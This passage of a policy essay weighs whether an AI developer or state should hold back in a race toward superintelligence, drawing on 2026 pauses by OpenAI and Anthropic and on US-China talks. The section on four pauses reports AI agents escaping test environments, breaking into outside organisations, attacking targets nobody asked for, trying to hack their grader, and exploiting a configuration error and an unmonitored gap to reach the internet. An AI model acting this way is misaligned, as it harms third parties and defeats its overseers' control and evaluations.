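This assumes that A would certainly finish first if it built. If A and its rival were equally likely to finish first, building would leave a 55 per cent risk, and the break-even chance would fall to 10 per cent.

Fear of living under B's rule raises these figures. Give extinction a value of 0 and an A-led order a value of 1, and let $v$ be the value of a B-led order. Suppose the order that follows mutual restraint is halfway between the two. If A is sure to finish first, the break-even chance becomes

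$$r = \frac{0.5 - 0.4v}{0.45 + 0.05v},$$

and it is half of that if the two are level.

| Value of a B-led order | Chance needed if A would certainly finish first | Chance needed if A and B are level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as an A-led one) | 20% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 43% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | no chance is enough | 56% |

If stopping means giving up the race, a state that is ahead needs much more confidence in its rival than a state that is level. This is another reason for a leader to use its lead to work on safety rather than drop out.

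McMahan would put $v$ fairly close to 1, since he thought most people would find life under Soviet rule worth living and later generations would at least exist. He also insisted on counting people in third countries, many of whom might not much care which superpower was dominant. Restraint is harder to justify under Kavka's principle. If B's rule counts as a disaster, holding back ends in some disaster whenever B goes on to build. Assuming A would finish first if it didn't hold back, restraint is then the safer course only if A has at least about a 56 per cent chance of getting B to hold back too.

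The nuclear record gives little reason to assume even twenty per cent for a rival that wants to build. Kennedy and the first President Bush got quick responses from rivals who already wanted the same thing, while Reagan kept testing throughout Gorbachev's first halt. A state with no better evidence about B would have trouble justifying an irrevocable exit, but it could more easily justify a pause that it can end.

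### An authoritarian or careless rival

The strongest objection to dropping out is that it hands the future to whoever stays in. If B is a dictatorship, A's restraint may let B gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this. Some of them doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence, which would make it pointless to ask who controls it, and others doubt that tyranny could be nearly as bad as extinction. He doesn't think either doubt is strong enough to justify ignoring the danger.

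Whether B's rule would be permanent matters a great deal. McMahan could treat Soviet domination as the lesser evil partly because he expected the occupiers to fail. They would have needed soldiers, informers and officials to hold down hundreds of millions of hostile people. A government with obedient AI systems might need far fewer human helpers, and its rule could last for generations. McMahan's concern for later generations would then count against living under B as well as against extinction, though only extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

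Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, breaks the argument for racing into four claims: some AI system could let one superpower dominate the world; it would be good if the United States were that superpower; the United States could build such a system soon enough; and trying to build it would still be the best US option once other countries had reacted. People who argue for racing usually defend only the last claim and take the other three for granted.

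He doubts the third claim most. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its will. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and have driven off almost everyone who has tried to make contact. The islanders are a poor example, as he partly concedes, because no modern state has much to gain by subduing them. The wars are better evidence, but in both the wars and the island's case the stronger side held back from the worst it could have done, and B might not. If a lead in AI brings less power than people think, falling behind is also less dangerous for A, which strengthens the case for restraint over racing.

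Mateusz also reports that, as of early 2025, the Chinese leadership seemed more interested in particular uses of AI than in world domination, so an American crash programme might create the race it was meant to win. That is a good reason to find out what a rival is doing before copying it, but it doesn't apply to A in the test case, where B is already building.

A better reply begins with the danger from A's own system. In Carlsmith's example, B's rule is a danger only in the 40 per cent of cases in which B builds first and humanity survives, while A has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone if it builds. That figure assumes A builds alone. With B close behind, A would be tempted to cut corners. Suppose a B-led order is worth half as much as an A-led one. At a 50 per cent risk, A would need a 63 per cent chance of getting B to hold back too for restraint to be worthwhile. If the race raised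 A's risk to 60 per cent, it would need only a 42 per cent chance, and at 70 per cent only 21. At 80 per cent, A should stop even if it is sure that B will not. Carlsmith similarly says that holding back can be best whatever the rival does, if two builders could fail separately and so add to each other's danger.

The objection changes if B is careless but not especially tyrannical. If B's system carried a 90 per cent risk of extinction, the break-even chance, counting only extinction, would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. A careful builder then has the same reason to stay in the race that George had to take the job, and A's leaders should ask whether outsiders agree that they are the careful ones. A can also make B's system safer without building its own. Carlsmith notes that a developer that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and share the results with everyone. If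 that research cut B's risk from 60 to 55 per cent, the break-even chance would fall from 20 to about 11 per cent, provided that B used the results.

None of these replies works if A is sure to finish first, its system would be no more dangerous for being built in a hurry, B will never stop or accept help, and life under B would be terrible. A leader who believed all this on good evidence and still refused to build could defend her choice only by saying that she must not be the one to cause the catastrophe. Her citizens could fairly answer that she had raised their chance of dying from 50 to 60 per cent so that someone else would be to blame.

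## Has anyone held back in the AI race so far?

Anthropic once promised to do roughly what A does in the test case. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

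Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the same idea as Tan's saviour premium. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic withdrew a promise to drop out of the race but kept the option of spending a lead by slowing down while ahead. It had decided in advance that it would probably build in the test case.

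Anthropic had never paused under the old promise, so neither the promise nor its withdrawal shows how a company behaves when it faces the danger. Events in the summer of 2026 provided better evidence.

### Four pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. A swarm of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring their work.

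OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some of its training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI was preparing to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources into safety. OpenAI said it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

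Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company said it had stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release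 in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

| What the company held back | For how long | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models close to release | two weeks in August, longer for its largest run | the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 that month |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training | several weeks | OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra |
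| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | beyond the planned date in October | by late November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3.1 Pro |

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is the closest that frontier AI has come to the test case. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the third day, and OpenAI still waited more than a week before resuming. A leading developer can therefore stop in the middle of the race and start again, which refutes the claim that a company literally cannot hold back.

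It is weaker evidence about displacement, because a developer can lose little ground in 11 days. Rankings do change quickly, though. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, only because others had released newer models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that OpenAI lost between weeks and months in total to failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release. In late November OpenAI was still ahead of every Chinese developer, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

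### Conscience, interest or repair?

All four decisions followed an accident or a failed test, so it is hard to tell what motivated them. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That gave it ordinary commercial reasons to stop, such as lawsuits, investigations and customers who won't buy a model that ignores its limits. OpenAI would have stopped until it had fixed the fault if it had cared only about profit, or if it had cared only about the danger and trusted the repair, and in either case it could have resumed work on 1 October.

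To tell the two apart, we would need a pause that began before anything had gone wrong, or one that continued after the repair at a real cost to the company. The shelved release comes closest, since OpenAI held back a product it was about to sell while its rivals were selling theirs. But a model that exceeds its authority is also a liability to its seller, so self-interest could explain the decision too. Secret papers written before Nixon and Gorbachev made their decisions helped to explain what they expected to lose, but no similar papers from OpenAI have become public.

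It is also unclear whether the repair was complete. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Even if the pauses were reactions to accidents, the companies chose them. OpenAI could have repaired its systems while training continued, and released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning. Companies also interpret accidents differently. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Ten days after he published this, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. The launch was consistent with the restraint he proposed, which did not require anyone to stop.

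### Amodei's condition

In his essay, Amodei argues that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, for two reasons. First, AI has been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly the summer of 2026. Second, the Hugging Face attack persuaded him that a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

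He says he saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models show many of the problems that safety research has to solve. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

Amodei calls this "pacing the frontier", and links the phrase to an open letter of the same name by employees of AI companies. His plan has three steps:

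1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own staff, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banks already have supervisors who work among their employees in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
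3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman soon promised OpenAI would match it. Admitting evaluators is the kind of openness that Fudenberg and Koh recommended for sustaining a slower pace, and it would make later promises easier to check. But it does not slow anything down, and both of the steps that would slow development depend on other people agreeing.

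Amodei also put a limit on the second step. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as saying that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. The measures he supports include refusing to sell China advanced chips and cracking down on chip smuggling, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Anthropic had taken a similar position in an earlier paper on the United States and China in 2028, which said that democracies must lead in developing AI.

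The most prominent call for restraint in 2026 asked American companies to slow down while they were ahead of China, and to end the slowdown before China caught up. This differs from what A does, and it is the form of unilateral restraint that the models support best.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in first place stands to gain from a rule that slows everyone. Karpf concludes that AI companies should not be the ones who police the pace, which would hold even if Amodei's fears were sincere. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that developers would not be "sacrificing commercial advantage". He may well believe everything he wrote about the danger. But Anthropic had both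 safety and commercial reasons to support the policy in September, so its support cannot show which mattered more.

Anthropic's decision in February is slightly more informative, because safety and commercial interest then conflicted. The company's old pledge might have forced it to stop and let others get ahead, and it withdrew the pledge. Anthropic would reply that letting less careful rivals get ahead would also have been bad for safety.

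### Washington's refusal

President Trump rejected slowing down, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He repeated the remark in November, according to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*), but said "SI" instead of "AI" because his administration now calls the technology "super intelligence".

Trump and Amodei agree on more than their quarrel suggests. Both want to keep China behind, and Amodei is stricter about how to do it, since Trump has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's most advanced. They disagree about whether the US should give up any of its lead by holding back.

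Trump's claim about displacement includes no date or measure. He doesn't say what the winner would gain, or why the country that comes second couldn't catch up. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has given a more specific reason for staying ahead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks and that American labs with a technological lead are the best defence. That is a good reason to keep better defensive tools than the attackers have, but it doesn't require the fastest possible progress. A country that is seven months ahead would still have the better tools if it slowed a little.

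On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers how the companies supervise their work but does not limit how fast they do it.

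After visiting China in November, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules on AI, though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit during that visit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The same report describes a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Meta is one of the companies trying to build superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither the pause nor the ban had become American policy by the end of November.

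### Is China racing?

Xi Jinping has described the danger in terms Amodei could accept. When he met Trump in November, he said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

However, the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called Amodei's slowdown an attempt to curb China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", in a passage that Alberto quotes. The charge is unfair to Amodei's motives but fairly accurate about his terms, which would keep China second and tighten the limits on its chips. A government can reject that offer and still prefer a mutual stop to a race. Nobody had offered China a mutual stop, so its refusal doesn't show which game it thinks it is playing.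 This is a security dilemma, because the measures that make Americans feel safe enough to slow down give China a reason to speed up.

Chinese companies were certainly building new models. Between June and August 2026, Z.ai released two, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, which it described as the most powerful in its series. Alibaba also has the roadmap towards superintelligence mentioned at the start of this report. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Anthropic accused Alibaba of running 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models to copy their abilities, a practice called distillation. Those exchanges concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, the skills an AI system would need to help build its successor.

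But distillation is a way of following closely behind a leader, so a country that relies on it may not be trying to finish first. China's approach to chips also suggests less urgency. Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to build its own chip industry. A government that expected the next few months to decide who rules the world would probably buy every chip it could get. China's leaders seem to be giving up some speed now so that the United States can't cut off their supply later, which makes sense if they expect the contest to last many years.

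The Chinese companies look more eager than their government. They have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases when new American rules made this harder. Z.ai would have gone faster if it could, so the delay doesn't count as restraint. Money limits the companies too. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

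The evidence therefore supports the claim that Chinese companies are working hard to stay close to the frontier and that their government wants them to. It does not establish that China has a national project to reach superintelligence first. In 1941, American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but the German research programme never came near one. The Chinese models, by contrast, already exist, and anyone can download most of them, but it is uncertain what Beijing wants them for. If American leaders are wrong about Beijing's aims, they might still be right to worry about falling behind, but they would be underestimating the chance that China would join a slowdown.

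### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi visited Washington later that month. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety through which each government could contact the other about incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks. The White House named these the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two governments would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

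The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself was held, since press accounts describe a conversation between the leaders and mention no separate session of officials. The main result, as Bessent described it the next day, was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Trump spoke more vaguely of "joint guardrails".

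VOA notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and the White House included the agreement in its published account of their meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more but is less binding. It would also be very hard to verify. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would still count as involved even if an officer approved every recommendation within seconds.

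The talks limit one use of AI, but neither government agreed to slow its development. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and three days before the summit the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The talks may still be worth having, because a working channel would let one government tell the other that an escaped system was not an attack. Osgood would have recommended starting with similarly small steps.

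### How long could one side wait?

Amodei, Trump and Bessent all base their arguments on the American lead, so its size matters. Epoch AI, the research organisation that tracks data centres, finds that Chinese models have matched American ones about seven months later on average. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds about two months to that estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for a while before releasing them. In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

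However, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese model scored only 3 per cent below the best American one, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure comes from a single set of tests, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. A small gap in scores can take many months to close, and Chinese models held only three of the top fifteen places. On a broader index cited by Tom's Hardware, the leading American model scored 65 in late November and the leading Chinese one scored 47.

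The seven months also reflect the help Chinese labs get from following American ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation cuts that lead in half. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could approach the frontier by copying, but would have to pass it on their own. The United States could then probably stop for between seven and thirteen months before China overtook it. OpenAI's 11 days would have used about a twentieth of the seven months.

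Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping, but the total delay is the same. If the United States is seven months ahead and drops to half speed while China continues as before, the lead lasts fourteen months, and American AI ends up seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts twenty-eight months and the delay is still seven months. Amodei wants an extra year or two. On these estimates, the United States could get about one year at best on its own, and would need China's cooperation or a larger lead to get a second.

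That calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, which ChinaTalk disputes. If American labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. This argument applies only to delayed releases, and the American labs would still be building the dangerous systems in-house. Slower development might also reduce the lead less than expected. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American labs that gave up half their computing power would then lose only about three months of their lead.

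Parrack goes further and argues that America's main advantage is its computing power, rather than its lead in months. By his count, the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one, enough to do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. After using up its lead on safety, the United States could match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips. He also thinks that the present lead is smaller than it looks while China can steal or copy American models, and that a slower pace would give labs time to secure them. His argument depends on the chip restrictions holding. It would also be weaker if China pooled its computing power in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

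All these figures describe the recent past. If AI systems take over most AI research, as Amodei fears they are starting to, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now, and so could each month a country gives up.

People draw opposite conclusions from similar estimates of the US lead over China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". ChinaTalk assumes a lead of about the same length and concludes that the United States could regulate on its own, without an agreement with China. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that more chip restrictions would not lead to a clear answer, because the fear of China has many sources besides the measured gap, including Chinese ambitions that people mistake for achievements.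 If the goal is a lead "as large as possible", no lead will ever be large enough to justify a pause, since any pause makes it smaller. A government that really intends to slow down later would have to say now how many months of its lead it is prepared to lose.
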